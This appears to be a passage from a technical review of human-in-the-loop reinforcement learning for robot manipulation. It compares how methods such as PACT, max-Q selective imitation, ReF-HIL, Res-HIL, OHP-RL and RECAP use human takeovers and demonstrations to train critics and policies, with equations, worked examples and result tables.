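Whether a critic makes this mistake depends on how it builds its targets. A critic trained on complete returns always makes it, because the return from step 50 includes the person's success. A critic that bootstraps (builds its target from its own estimate for the next step) also makes it if it uses the next *recorded* action, because the person chose the action after step 59. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ALOE*, point out that both kinds of critic evaluate the mixture of people and past policies that filled the buffer, which no robot can run by itself.

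HIL-SERL and PACT bootstrap from the action that the *current policy* would take, so the target for step 59 is 0.99 times the value of the policy's action at step 60. If the policy would keep going the wrong way and the critic correctly values that action at 0, step 59 gets a value of 0, and later updates can carry the low value back to step 50. If the policy has learned to perform the rescue itself, 0.61 is the right value for step 50, because the robot can recover without help.

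The error remains if the critic rates the policy's untried action at step 60 about as highly as the person's action, as in the earlier example of a missed slot. Step 59 then gets about 0.67, and step 50 again gets 0.61.

Bootstrapping from the current policy can also be unstable, because the critic has to rate actions that the buffer barely covers. ALOE compared the two kinds of target in laundry-folding tests, using critics that didn't take the robot's actions into account. Policies trained with the bootstrapping critic succeeded 50% of the time, and those trained with the complete-return critic succeeded 45% of the time. Each figure has a margin of about six points, so the test doesn't show which target is better. Success rose to 59% with a critic that bootstrapped and also rated individual actions.

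### Finding the faulty segment

PACT starts by training a small network on the demonstrations to estimate progress through the task, from 0 to 1. The network's inputs are the changes in the camera images and arm position since the start of the attempt. The label for step t of a demonstration with T steps is t/T, so no manual annotation is needed. A second, weaker training term ties the estimates in the last tenth of each demonstration to the discounted return.

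After each rescued attempt, PACT runs this network over the recording and looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress falls by more than 0.045 within four steps. The faulty segment starts at that point, t_a, and ends at t_r, when the estimate begins to rise for three steps in a row. If it never does, the segment ends at the last step before the takeover. In the 100-step example, a perfect detector would set t_a to 50 and t_r to 59.

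The threshold is fairly demanding. In a 100-step demonstration, progress rises by 0.01 per step, so a robot that retraced the demonstrator's path at the same speed would lose only 0.04 in four steps and escape detection. A robot that had simply stopped would escape too, although people often take over when progress stalls. (PACT's settings also include a five-step "fallback window", which may cover attempts where the network finds no drop.)

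The researchers checked the segments that PACT detected as faulty against the arm's recorded movements. In these segments, the arm's direction differed from that of the nearest demonstration by 64° to 83° on average, depending on the task, compared with 39° to 55° elsewhere. The arm's path was also less direct, though only slightly on two of the five tasks. These checks show that PACT finds movement unlike the demonstrations, but they don't establish that the movement is a mistake, because a robot that had discovered a better route would also move in an unfamiliar direction.

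### Using the takeover to correct the critic

PACT treats each takeover as a comparison between two actions in the same state, s_h. One is the person's first action, a_H, and the other is an action a_π sampled from the policy at that moment. The method assumes that the person's action is better and measures how far the critic disagrees:

A_cf = max(Q̄(s_h, a_π) − Q̄(s_h, a_H), 0).

Here Q̄ is the lower estimate from two slowly updated copies of the critic. The researchers call A_cf a counterfactual advantage because it concerns what the policy would have done if the person hadn't stepped in. A_cf is zero if the critic already rates the person's action at least as highly as the policy's.

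PACT then subtracts a share of A_cf from the Bellman target of every step in the faulty segment:

y_t = r_t + γQ̄(s_{t+1}, π(s_{t+1})) − ω(t)A_cf, where ω(t) = exp(−β(t_r − t)/(t_r − t_a)).

The weight ω rises from e^(−β) at the start of the segment to 1 at the end, because the first actions may have been reasonable exploration, while the last ones are more clearly connected to the takeover. Targets outside the segment don't change.

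Suppose the critic rates the robot's action at 0.70 and the person's at 0.60, so A_cf is 0.10. With β = 2, the target falls by about 0.014 at step 50, 0.037 halfway through the segment and 0.10 at step 59. The experiments used β = 3, which makes the reduction at step 50 only 0.005.

These amounts are small next to a false credit of 0.61, but they can add up. Subtracting a number from a Bellman target has the same effect as adding a negative reward, and negative rewards accumulate as updates carry them back to earlier steps. If the policy would still take all ten recorded actions and A_cf stayed at 0.10, the total reduction at step 50 would be about 0.42, leaving the first mistake with a value of 0.19. PACT therefore works much like RLIF's penalty for needing help, except that it spreads the penalty over a segment, scales it by the critic's disagreement with the person, and drops it once the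 disagreement is gone.

### Training the policy on the same comparison

A corrected critic affects the policy only indirectly, so PACT also adds a term to the actor's loss. If ā is the policy's average action in the takeover state, the extra term is

‖ā − a_H‖² + 1/(‖ā − a_π‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first part pulls the policy towards the person's action, and the second pushes it away from the action the person replaced. PACT adds this term with a weight of 0.2.

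A more common approach would train the policy to give the person's action a higher probability than its own. PACT shows that the gradient of such a loss can grow as 1/σ², where σ is the spread of the policy's actions. Halving the spread can therefore quadruple the gradient, which could destabilise training just as the policy becomes confident. A loss on the average action avoids this because its gradient has a limit that doesn't depend on σ.

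Because of its second part, however, the loss by itself would teach the policy to overshoot the person's correction. If the robot chose 0.3 for a single movement on a scale from −1 to 1, the person chose 0.5, and ε is close to zero, the loss is 25 at the person's action but only 2.3 at the maximum of 1. The critic therefore has to keep the policy from overshooting.

### Results on five tasks

The researchers compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations per task. Both methods used the same networks and training set-up. The table shows the success rate of the trained policy, the share of training steps under human control, and the training time in minutes.

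| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control, PACT | Minutes, HIL-SERL | Minutes, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster lever | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% | 23.2 | 21.4 |
| Insert a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% | 51.8 | 30.3 |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| Move a toy eggplant to a plate | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% | 110.8 | 94.5 |
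| Move a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% | 142.6 | 122.1 |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% | 80.7 | 63.0 |

PACT did better than HIL-SERL on every task and every measure. If all steps took the same time, average human control per task fell from about 40 minutes to 24. The peg task accounts for over two-fifths of the average gain in success. Without it, the average success rates would be 87.5% for PACT and 70% for HIL-SERL.

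The PACT paper doesn't give the number of test trials or training runs behind each rate, so it's hard to say how much of the gap on a single task is chance. HIL-SERL was also the only baseline, and it can do much better with more time. It reached 100% on a USB-insertion task after about five hours in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026). PACT's results are evidence of faster learning in the first hour or two, but they don't show that HIL-SERL would have stayed at 58%.

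The researchers removed parts of PACT on the block-insertion task and measured performance after 30 minutes. Full PACT succeeded 90% of the time, with people in control for 32.5% of steps. Without the critic correction, success fell to 60% and human control rose to 41.3%. Without the extra actor loss, success fell to 80% and human control rose to 45.0%. The critic correction seems to have mattered more for success and the actor loss more for reducing human control, though this result comes from one task.

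This test removed the search for faulty segments together with the correction, so it doesn't show whether the search itself helps. Penalising a fixed number of steps before each takeover might have worked as well. Other methods use rules that need no progress estimate. *RAPID* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, gives a reward of −10 to the robot's last action before each takeover. It doesn't treat the takeover as the end of the episode, so the mistake still gets credit for the person's later success, minus the penalty. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* assigns the outcome only to steps the policy takes after the person hands back control, so the mistake gets neither credit nor blame from it. If the person always finishes the task, the outcome isn't assigned to any step.

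### Did the value estimates improve?

The researchers also compared each critic's estimates with the actual discounted returns in the segments that PACT flagged as faulty. On all five tasks, HIL-SERL's estimates were too high, by 0.019 to 0.114, and PACT's were too low, by 0.042 to 0.152.

PACT's critic was less accurate on four of the five tasks when measured by distance from the return. But the return is the wrong target here because it includes the success that the person achieved, so an estimate that matched it exactly would still give the mistake credit for the rescue. HIL-SERL's critic rated the mistakes even higher than the return, which is good evidence that the problem is real. PACT was right to lower the estimates, but nobody knows how low they should be, because finding out would require letting the robot continue without help many times from the same states. The researchers describe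 the correction as a way to reduce systematic overestimation, not as a precise value for each step.

### Do demonstrations progress steadily?

PACT's labels assume that a demonstrator makes equal progress at every step. If someone pauses for 20 steps in a 100-step demonstration, the labels still rise by 0.20, and the network may learn that standing still is progress. *Yuheng* (2026) reports that labels based on elapsed time make progress models too optimistic about attempts that stall or go backwards. *SARM* (2025) gives the example of folding a T-shirt, where the duration and order of movements vary between demonstrations. It therefore divides each demonstration into annotated stages and assumes steady progress only within a stage. The PACT researchers acknowledge that repetitive tasks and tasks that require moving backwards could mislead their network, and that its errors would then pass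 to the critic.

A network trained only on successful demonstrations has also never seen a failure. Gu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProgressFlip* that such models systematically overestimate progress when a real failure occurs. Their model learns from takeovers as well. Given two moments in an attempt, it estimates how many steps of progress separate them. The label is the actual number of steps for moments after a takeover, but for moments before it, the training loss requires only that the estimate be negative. This is because a stalled robot and one undoing its work lose progress at different rates.

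On real-robot recordings that the models hadn't trained on, ProgressFlip's estimates dropped in 85.4% of failures. Four other progress models trained for the same tasks had rates between 48.5% and 66.7%. PACT's network wasn't among them, but the comparison suggests that detecting failures from progress estimates is harder than PACT's simple rule implies.

Gu and colleagues also found a version of PACT's original problem. ProgressFlip scores each moment by comparing it with one a fixed number of steps later. If the later moment falls after a person has taken over, the score includes that person's recovery. On a task in which the robot mixed a whiskey sour, including the recovery raised the average score just before takeovers from −0.16 to +0.15, so failing behaviour looked like progress. They fix this by ending the comparison at the takeover.

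Neither ProgressFlip nor PACT helps much if people step in before anything has visibly gone wrong. In a simulated pouring task, operators had to take over before the liquid spilled, so the recordings contained few clear failures. ProgressFlip and the strongest alternative both succeeded 52% of the time. PACT would have the same difficulty, since it relies on a drop in progress before the takeover.

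### Is the person's action better?

PACT's second assumption is that the person's first action is better than what the policy would have done. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a similar assumption in their study of when people take over. Their learned critics rated the person's action above the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. In 30% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal. The average human correction led to a path about three times as long as the best one, compared with about twice as long for demonstrations. The critics may undervalue a good strategy that differs from the one they learned.

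A poor correction can still follow a real mistake. If the robot was about to knock something over, it is right to lower the value of the steps before the takeover, even if the person then responds clumsily. Bad corrections affect the actor loss more, because it pulls the policy towards the person's action regardless of its quality.

Using only the first action of each takeover is also risky because that action may be a hesitation. *ROVE* (2026) describes how even skilled operators of humanoid robots often hesitate or pull their hands back just after taking over, while they adjust to the robot's posture. In its tests, HG-DAgger, which copies these movements along with the rest of the takeover, produced a hesitant policy that did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. ROVE therefore places its failure penalty at the end of the adjustment period instead of at the takeover. Arms controlled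 with a 3D mouse, like the one in PACT's experiments, usually allow smoother takeovers, so this may matter little for PACT's own results, but it could matter a great deal on a humanoid.

### Can the critic supply its own correction?

PACT uses the same critic that made the error to set the size of its correction. This can still work because the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. At a takeover, the critic will therefore often rate the policy's action above the person's, so the correction will be active when the critic is overestimating. Late in training, however, the policy's action may have a higher rating because it is better than the person's, and an unnecessary takeover would then lower the value of good behaviour.

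The correction can also stop too early. Suppose the critic rates the person's action at 0.68 and the policy's at 0.67, while the true value of the policy's action is 0. The critic ranks the two actions correctly, so A_cf is zero, and step 59 keeps a target of about 0.66, which is nearly all of the false credit. This happens when the critic has generalised from the rescue to the policy's own action, which is how the problem arose.

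*ReF-HIL* raises a related objection, that human actions can remain undervalued even when the critic ranks them correctly. Early in training, the critic might rate the person's action at 0.05 and the robot's at 0.02, although the person went on to earn a return of 0.68. PACT makes no correction, because the person's action already ranks higher. If the ratings were reversed, PACT would lower the values of the steps before the takeover, but it still wouldn't raise the rating of the person's action. That rating rises only when ordinary Bellman updates carry the reward back 39 steps from the end of the task. ReF-HIL's experiments didn't include PACT, so they don't show how much this slows PACT down. PACT's actor loss may reduce the problem, since it pulls the policy towards the person's action however low the critic rates it.

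## How closely a policy should follow human actions: max-Q selective imitation

PACT's actor loss pulls the policy towards the person's action equally strongly no matter how the critic rates that action. Many methods that learn from people include a similar pull, but they differ in how strong it is and when it stops. Max-Q selective imitation, which Wang and Wang introduced in August 2026, has one of the simplest rules. The policy copies a stored action only if the critic rates it above the action the policy would take itself.

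### The critic's value minus a distance

A policy-similarity objective usually has the same form as the anchored objectives of offline reinforcement learning:

maximise Q(s, π(s)) − λ d(π(s), a_H),

averaged over recorded states, where a_H is the human's action in state s and d is a distance. As before, λ sets the strength of the pull, and a poor majority of recordings pulls the policy towards poor behaviour.

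The simplest distance is squared error, which *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) uses in exactly this formula. This penalty comes from TD3+BC, a standard offline algorithm introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles Q and halves the relative weight of the penalty. TD3+BC corrects for this by dividing Q by its average absolute value.

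Log-likelihood suits policies that assign a probability to each action. The distance is −log π(a_H|s), which is large when the policy gives the human's action a low probability. For a bell-shaped policy with a fixed spread, this is squared error with a different scale. A policy with two peaks can give high probability to passing a parked car on the left or on the right and low probability to steering into it, which squared error can't represent.

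KL divergence compares the policy with the whole distribution of human behaviour, β:

KL(π‖β) = E[log π(a|s) − log β(a|s)], with a drawn from π.

Suppose people pass the car on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A policy that always goes left has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while one that drives straight ahead, which nobody did, has an infinite divergence. This version therefore lets the policy drop some of the actions people took but not add new ones. It also requires an estimate of β. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier review that found no dramatic differences between distances of this kind.

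The choice of λ matters more. Suppose a person moves a gripper at 2 cm per second and the best speed is 4. The critic was trained only on speeds near 2, and its estimate keeps rising by 0.1 for each extra centimetre per second. If the policy maximises this estimate minus λ times the squared difference from the person's speed, it settles at 2 + 0.05/λ. With λ at 0.1, it moves at 2.5, only slightly faster than the person. With λ at 0.005, it moves at 12, far outside the critic's training data. A λ of 0.025 gives the best speed, but choosing that value requires already knowing what the best speed is.

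Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured this trade-off for TD3+BC on nine simulated walking tasks. The average score was 62.6 when the critic's weight was 0.2 times that of the imitation term, and it was highest at a weight of 3. It averaged 41.9 for weights between 3 and 20, and 19.3 for weights between 20 and 80. Imitating too weakly lowered the score far more than imitating too strongly, perhaps because some of the datasets came from experts, where copying is already a good strategy.

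The proposed remedy is a chain of four actors, where the first stays close to the data and each later one stays close to the actor before it. Over the middle range, the last actor averaged 79.9. It isn't clear that tying each actor to the previous one produced this score, because a control that tied the later actors to the first one did about as well.

### The Q-filter and DAPG

If the pull is useful early and harmful late, one answer is to switch it off where it no longer helps. In their block-stacking work, Nair and colleagues introduced the Q-filter, which applies the squared-error term only where

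Q(s, a_H) > Q(s, π(s)).

Elsewhere the actor follows the critic alone. Without the imitation term, the arm took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never managed the taller towers. With four blocks it learned to place one more block and then stop, because continuing risked knocking over what it had built. The filter sped up learning on three blocks but gave mixed results on taller towers. Those tasks gave a reward for each block placed, so the researchers suspect that learning there depended less on the demonstrations and suffered less from their flaws.

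The filter depends on the critic's accuracy, so with an untrained critic it will discard good demonstrations along with bad ones. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) therefore adds a tolerance, so that the policy keeps copying the human's action unless the critic rates the policy's own action as clearly better.

DAPG, the earlier baseline for HIL-SERL, instead reduces the weight on imitation on a schedule. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) first clone a policy from 25 demonstrations, then train it by reinforcement learning with an extra imitation term. In iteration k, the weight of that term is 0.1 × 0.95^k times the largest advantage in the agent's latest data. Ignoring changes in the largest advantage, the weight halves about every 14 iterations.

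DAPG keeps using the demonstrations after cloning because different parts become useful at different times. On a hammering task, the cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The recordings of the swing only become useful once the agent can hold the hammer reliably. On four tasks with a simulated hand, DAPG reached 90% success after the equivalent of 3 to 6 hours of robot time, compared with 16 to 98 hours for reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards. But DAPG reduces the weight on good and bad demonstrations alike, following a schedule that doesn't depend on whether the policy performs as well as the demonstrators yet.

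### Advantage-weighted regression

Advantage-weighted regression keeps copying throughout training but copies better actions more. It follows from the KL version of the objective. The distribution that maximises the expected advantage minus τ times KL(π‖β) is

π*(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/τ),

which is the recorded behaviour with each action's probability scaled up or down by its advantage. The actions in the buffer are already samples from β, so the algorithm can approach π* by maximising exp(A(s,a)/τ) log π(a|s) over the buffer. This is behaviour cloning with weights, and it needs no estimate of β.

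The main versions differ in how they estimate the advantage. The original, *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), uses observed returns. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a bootstrapping critic for the current policy. It is designed for agents that start from recordings and then practise. Earlier methods estimated β explicitly, and those estimates got worse as new experience arrived, which hindered the policy's improvement. AWAC learned to spin a pen with a simulated hand after 120,000 steps, or about 20 minutes of robot time.

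IQL, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), goes further and never uses the critic's estimate for an unrecorded action. It estimates the value of a state with a lopsided average of the values of its recorded actions. At a setting of 0.9, errors on actions better than the estimate count nine times as much as errors on worse ones. If half the recorded actions are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and IQL's is 0.9. This way, the critic estimates what a good choice among the recorded actions would achieve.

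This caution limits the policy to imitating what is in the buffer. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) used 15,488 training runs to compare ways of turning a critic into a policy. Maximising the critic with an imitation term almost always did best, and advantage-weighted regression often did much worse.

### How max-Q selective imitation works

Wang and Wang object that advantage weighting keeps pulling the policy towards old actions even after the policy has learned better ones. Their method adds the policy's own action to the candidates for imitation.

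The critic scores chunks, which are short runs of consecutive actions. Its training target for each recorded chunk is the discounted return that followed in that attempt, with no bootstrapping. In a successful attempt, the target for every earlier step therefore includes the final reward directly, so Bellman updates aren't needed to propagate it back.

The actor then compares two actions in each sampled state, its own action π(s) and the stored action a_b. It takes whichever has the higher rating as its target, a*, and minimises

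‖π(s) − a*‖².

The rule has no λ, threshold or blending, and it doesn't require a record of whether a person or the robot produced the stored action. Wang and Wang can average the ratings from several critics to reduce noise in the comparison.

They describe this as an automatic switch from learning from people to self-improvement, but the self-improvement is weaker than that suggests. When the critic rates the policy's own action higher than the human's, the target is that same action, so the loss is zero and the policy doesn't change. The policy can outperform the people it learns from only if exploration or chance generalisation produces a better action, that action enters the buffer, and the critic later rates it above the policy's usual choice.

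### One state under four rules

Suppose that in some state the person moved a joint by 0.2 and the policy would move it by 0.6. The critic rates the human action 0.4 and the policy's 0.5.

Plain imitation doesn't use the ratings and moves the policy's action from 0.6 towards the human's 0.2. Adding the critic's value helps only if λ, the weight on the imitation penalty, is small enough. With squared error and λ = 1, the policy's action scores 0.5 − 0.16 = 0.34, which is still below the human action's 0.4.

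The Q-filter drops the imitation term because 0.4 is less than 0.5. The actor then adjusts its action to increase the critic's estimate, and if the estimate keeps rising beyond 0.6, the action does too.

Advantage weighting needs a value for the state. If that value is 0.5, the human action has an advantage of −0.1. Kostrikov and colleagues multiplied advantages by 3 or 10 in their main tests, which would give the human action a weight of 0.74 or 0.37. The policy still learns to copy the human action, but less strongly. The policy's own action gets no weight unless the robot has tried it and stored the result.

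The max-Q rule picks the policy's action as the target and leaves the policy at 0.6.

If the ratings were reversed, all four rules would pull the policy towards the human action. The danger is greater when the critic is wrong. Suppose it overrates the policy's action, which is really worth 0.1. Plain imitation would then be right by luck, and advantage weighting would correct the policy slowly. The Q-filter would let the policy follow the critic's error further. The max-Q rule would keep the mistake, without making it worse, until a failed attempt lowered the rating.

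### Ninety-nine per cent in half an hour

Wang and Wang tested the method on two simulated assembly tasks (Peg Insertion and Square) and on a real arm that had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a computer's motherboard. Training on the real task started from 20 demonstrations. The table gives each method's best success rate and the hours of training needed to reach it. ACT is a network that predicts a block of actions at once, and a flow policy generates actions by gradually refining random noise.

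| Method | Peg Insertion | Square | USB (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Q with ACT | 99%, 0.32 h | 99%, 0.38 h | 99%, 0.5 h |
| Max-Q with a flow policy | 96%, 0.50 h | 96%, 0.60 h | 96%, 0.8 h |
| Version without a chunked policy | 96%, 0.67 h | 96%, 0.80 h | 96%, 1.0 h |
| HIL-SERL | 100%, 3.19 h | 100%, 3.85 h | 100%, 5.0 h |
| E2HiL | 90%, 2.36 h | 10%, 2.36 h | 90%, 3.7 h |
| EXPO | 30%, 1.55 h | 10%, 2.07 h | 30%, 2.4 h |

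EXPO makes limited, critic-guided adjustments to the actions of a base policy.

On the USB task, max-Q took 30 minutes to reach 99%, while HIL-SERL took about 5 hours to reach 100%. The comparison is uneven. In the simulated tests, HIL-SERL's time covers all its recorded training, while every other method's time starts at its first saved checkpoint. The times are also for each method's peak, so HIL-SERL may have passed 96% or 99% well before it reached 100%. Neither difference is likely to explain a tenfold gap, and on Peg Insertion max-Q also used about 8,800 environment steps, compared with HIL-SERL's 200,000. The baseline results are somewhat suspect, though, because E2HiL has identical step counts and times on the two simulated tasks, with 90% success on one and 10% on the other.

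A bigger problem is that the experiments don't show which part of the method produced the results. Wang and Wang plan ablations that compare return-fitted with bootstrapping critics and selective with full imitation, among others, but report none of them. They also didn't compare max-Q with HG-DAgger, which copies every correction and has no critic. ACT was designed for imitation and can do well by imitation alone, so much of the speed might come from using a better network to imitate people.

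### A critic that depends on who filled the buffer

Max-Q fits its critic to complete returns, so the critic estimates the value of the mixed behaviour that filled the buffer, not of the current policy, and its estimate for a mistake includes reward earned after a later rescue. In the 100-step example used for PACT, the robot's first wrong move had an observed return of 0.61. If the critic underrates the policy's newer, correct move at 0.55, the max-Q rule will copy the mistake. The rule doesn't use intervention labels, so it treats an action that a person had to correct like any other stored action.

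Good actions can also get low ratings if bad behaviour usually followed them. Kostrikov and colleagues tested a small maze with data from one perfect run and 99 random ones. A critic that estimated the value of the recorded behaviour gave states far from the goal almost no value, because random movement from there seldom reached it. The resulting policy was poor. IQL came close to the best policy on the same data.

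Such critics can still be useful. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained a critic on the recorded behaviour alone and improved the policy only once. On medium-quality recordings of the simulated runner HalfCheetah, this scored 55.6, compared with 47.4 for a version that kept re-estimating values as the policy changed. On random recordings it scored lower, 6.9 compared with 16.3. They argue that repeated re-estimation amplifies the critic's errors, so the simpler critic does better when the behaviour is already fairly good.

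A human-in-the-loop buffer is much closer to the good case. It starts with demonstrations, people turn many failures into successes, and the robot's own attempts improve. That may be why max-Q learned so fast, even though methods based on complete returns were about ten times slower than bootstrapping ones in the AWAC paper's HalfCheetah experiments. With unskilled operators or rare interventions, the buffer would be more like the maze.

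### ReF-HIL: a region around human actions

*ReF-HIL* treats human actions as a good guide to roughly where to act but a poor guide to the exact action. The method learns to score the actions in each state, with high scores near recorded human actions, and trains a reference policy on successful human data with IQL. An action is allowed if its score is at least 90% of the score of the reference policy's action. Inside this region, called the Human Action Fence, the actor follows the critic with no imitation penalty. Outside it, the method replaces the critic's estimate with the reference action's value minus a penalty that grows with distance, so no outside action is valued above the reference action.

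The region of allowed actions is narrow where people acted consistently. If the score is a single bell curve centred on the reference action, the region extends only about 0.46 standard deviations to each side.

ReF-HIL also uses the IQL critic to keep the online critic from undervaluing the reference action. For each takeover, it ranks up to ten of the preceding robot actions below the reference action. On five real tasks with 20 demonstrations each, ReF-HIL reached 90% success within 18 to 63 minutes, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. HIL-SERL's final rates were between 0% and 16.7%, far below what its developers reported on their own tasks with more training time.

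On a task that involved routing two cables, the researchers tested whether the policy should copy the reference action more closely. They kept the limit on how far the policy could move from that action and added a squared-error penalty for differences within the limit. After about 70 minutes, this version succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% without the penalty and 65% for the reference policy. Each version had one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The limit matters less than the value guidance. Removing the limit lowered success on cable routing by 18 points and slightly raised it on gear assembly, while removing the value guidance cut success on cable routing from 95% to 47%.

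### Res-HIL: corrections to a frozen policy

To stay near human behaviour, Res-HIL trains an ACT policy on 20 demonstrations, freezes it, and trains a second network to add a correction to each of its actions. The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins with the skill it learned from imitation. When a person takes over, the target for the correction is the human action minus the frozen policy's action. The actor's loss combines the critic's value, a small penalty on large corrections, and the squared error between the correction and that target.

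In *Res-HIL*, this raised the frozen policies' success rates from 28–70% to 88–100% on five tasks. HIL-SERL did nearly as well on the three insertion tasks but never succeeded at routing and inserting a cable. That task is longer, and starting from a working policy helps most there.

Res-HIL needed the imitation term. Without it, the robot reached 20% success on an easy peg task after 30 minutes, while the full method reached 100% in eight minutes. ReF-HIL's result suggests otherwise, but the two tests concern different stages of learning. Res-HIL's correcting network starts with no information about which corrections are useful, and the human examples provide it. ReF-HIL's constraint had already brought the policy close to human actions, so an added imitation term could only keep it there.

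Staying close to human actions made the robot somewhat slower. Successful insertions took 2.0 to 2.7 seconds with HIL-SERL and 2.7 to 6.0 seconds with Res-HIL. The largest difference was on a task where the robot had to insert one edge of a lid before the other. HIL-SERL often pushed the lid straight through the opening, which was quick but could damage the parts. The researchers counted those attempts as failures, which lowered its success rate from 100% to 84%. The human recordings reflected a preference for careful insertion, which a policy could violate by taking a faster route to success.

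### OHP-RL: which way to move, and when

OHP-RL treats an intervention as a comparison between the person's action, a_p, and the action it replaced, a_w. It adds this term to the actor's loss, where a is the policy's current action:

g(s) × (‖a − a_p‖ − ‖a − a_w‖).

The term pulls the policy towards the person's preferred action and away from the rejected one. Unlike PACT's version, it doesn't reward overshooting. Once the policy has moved past the preferred action, directly away from the rejected one, its distances from the two actions grow at the same rate, so the increases cancel.

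The gate, g(s), sets the strength of the pull in each state. In states from the demonstrations and interventions, its target is a smooth function of how much higher the critic rates the person's action than the policy's. In the earlier example, where the person's action is rated 0.4 and the policy's 0.5, the target is 0.475. With the ratings reversed, it is 0.525. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the target in these states stays between 0.27 and 0.73. In states from the robot's own experience, the target is zero. The gate therefore changes much more gradually than the Q-filter or max-Q, and the policy is still pulled towards a human action that the critic rates lower than the policy's own.

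The ablations in *OHP-RL* suggest that the critic's comparison contributes little to success. On a bell-pressing task, the full method and a version whose gate had a constant target of 0.5 in the human data both succeeded every time, though the second took 3.0 seconds rather than 2.4. A version with no learned gate, which applied the same pull toward human actions everywhere in the human data, succeeded only 76% of the time, so learning where to apply the pull seems to have mattered more than measuring how much better the person was.

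On the harder tasks, OHP-RL succeeded 70% of the time at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag, compared with 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL. SiLRI, which keeps a more direct imitation constraint, reached 46% and 66%. When the researchers made the sandbag interventions deliberately crude, so that they moved the arm out of danger instead of towards the goal, SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A retreat is a bad action to copy exactly, but it still shows that the robot should stop what it was doing.

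## Labelling data by quality instead of discarding it: RECAP

Max-Q and related methods determine which recorded actions a policy should copy, or how strongly it should copy them. RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies) trains the policy to copy all of them, but labels each one as good or bad. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "good" label as part of its input. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence used RECAP to train a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The training data combined demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections.

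### From outcomes to labels

A person first marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step before the last earns a reward of −1, and the last step earns 0 in a success or a large penalty in a failure. A second, smaller network, called the value function, learns to predict the return from the images and the instruction. In a successful attempt, the return is minus the number of steps left, so the value function in effect estimates the time to completion.

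The advantage measures whether the next 50 steps, about a second of movement, bring the robot closer to completion than expected. Suppose the value function predicts that the task will take 400 more steps. If it predicts 330 after the 50 steps, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress, and the advantage is +20. If it predicts 380, the advantage is −30.

This can trace a failure back to the earlier mistake that caused it. Physical Intelligence's 2025 announcement, *π∗0.6*, gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's portafilter at the wrong angle and then struggles to insert it. If the value function has learned that such grips lead to trouble, its estimate worsens at the grip, well before the failed insertion.

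RECAP labels an action as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each task. The policy is first pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For this stage, they chose thresholds that labelled about 30% of the data as good, so most of the human demonstration data did not qualify. For the robot's later practice, they usually aimed for 40%. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they raised the threshold until only about 10% qualified, because the robot already succeeded nearly every time but was slow.

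### How poor data can teach without being copied

RECAP adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input and trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action. In the earlier dataset, 90 recordings of a decision contain the action −1 and received no reward, while 10 contain +1 and succeeded. The policy learns to output −1 after a negative label and +1 after a positive one. At run time the label is always positive, so the policy outputs +1, however many poor recordings there were.

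Those 90 recordings still train the parts of the network that both cases share, such as the layers that recognise a crumpled shirt. Advantage-weighted regression would give them little influence, and Amin and colleagues object that this method wastes much of the data.

Bayes' rule connects the labels to the anchored objectives of offline reinforcement learning. If β(a|s) is the recorded behaviour and I means that an action is an improvement, then

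β(a|s, I) = β(a|s) × P(I|s,a) / P(I|s).

The left side is what the policy learns to output after a positive label. The right side is the recorded behaviour, with each action made more or less likely according to its chance of being an improvement. An earlier theoretical result guarantees that a policy reweighted in this way performs at least as well as the recorded behaviour.

Raising the ratio on the right to a power above 1 exaggerates the difference between good and ordinary behaviour. The policy can do this at run time because RECAP omits the label from 30% of training examples, which teaches it the ordinary behaviour too. High powers can make the robot's movements too aggressive, so the researchers relied mainly on the threshold.

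The guarantee assumes the advantage is an average over possible outcomes, but RECAP estimates it from a single attempt. Like return weighting, its labels can therefore favour lucky gambles over safer choices that are better on average. RECAP reduces this risk by looking only 50 steps ahead, so later luck doesn't affect the estimate. But in pre-training it uses the whole episode's outcome, which makes the labels noisier.

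### Corrections always count as good

Training on a particular task starts with demonstrations that all carry the positive label. The robot then practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. After each round, RECAP retrains both networks on all the data for that task. It starts each time from their pre-trained versions, which prevents errors from building up over the rounds.

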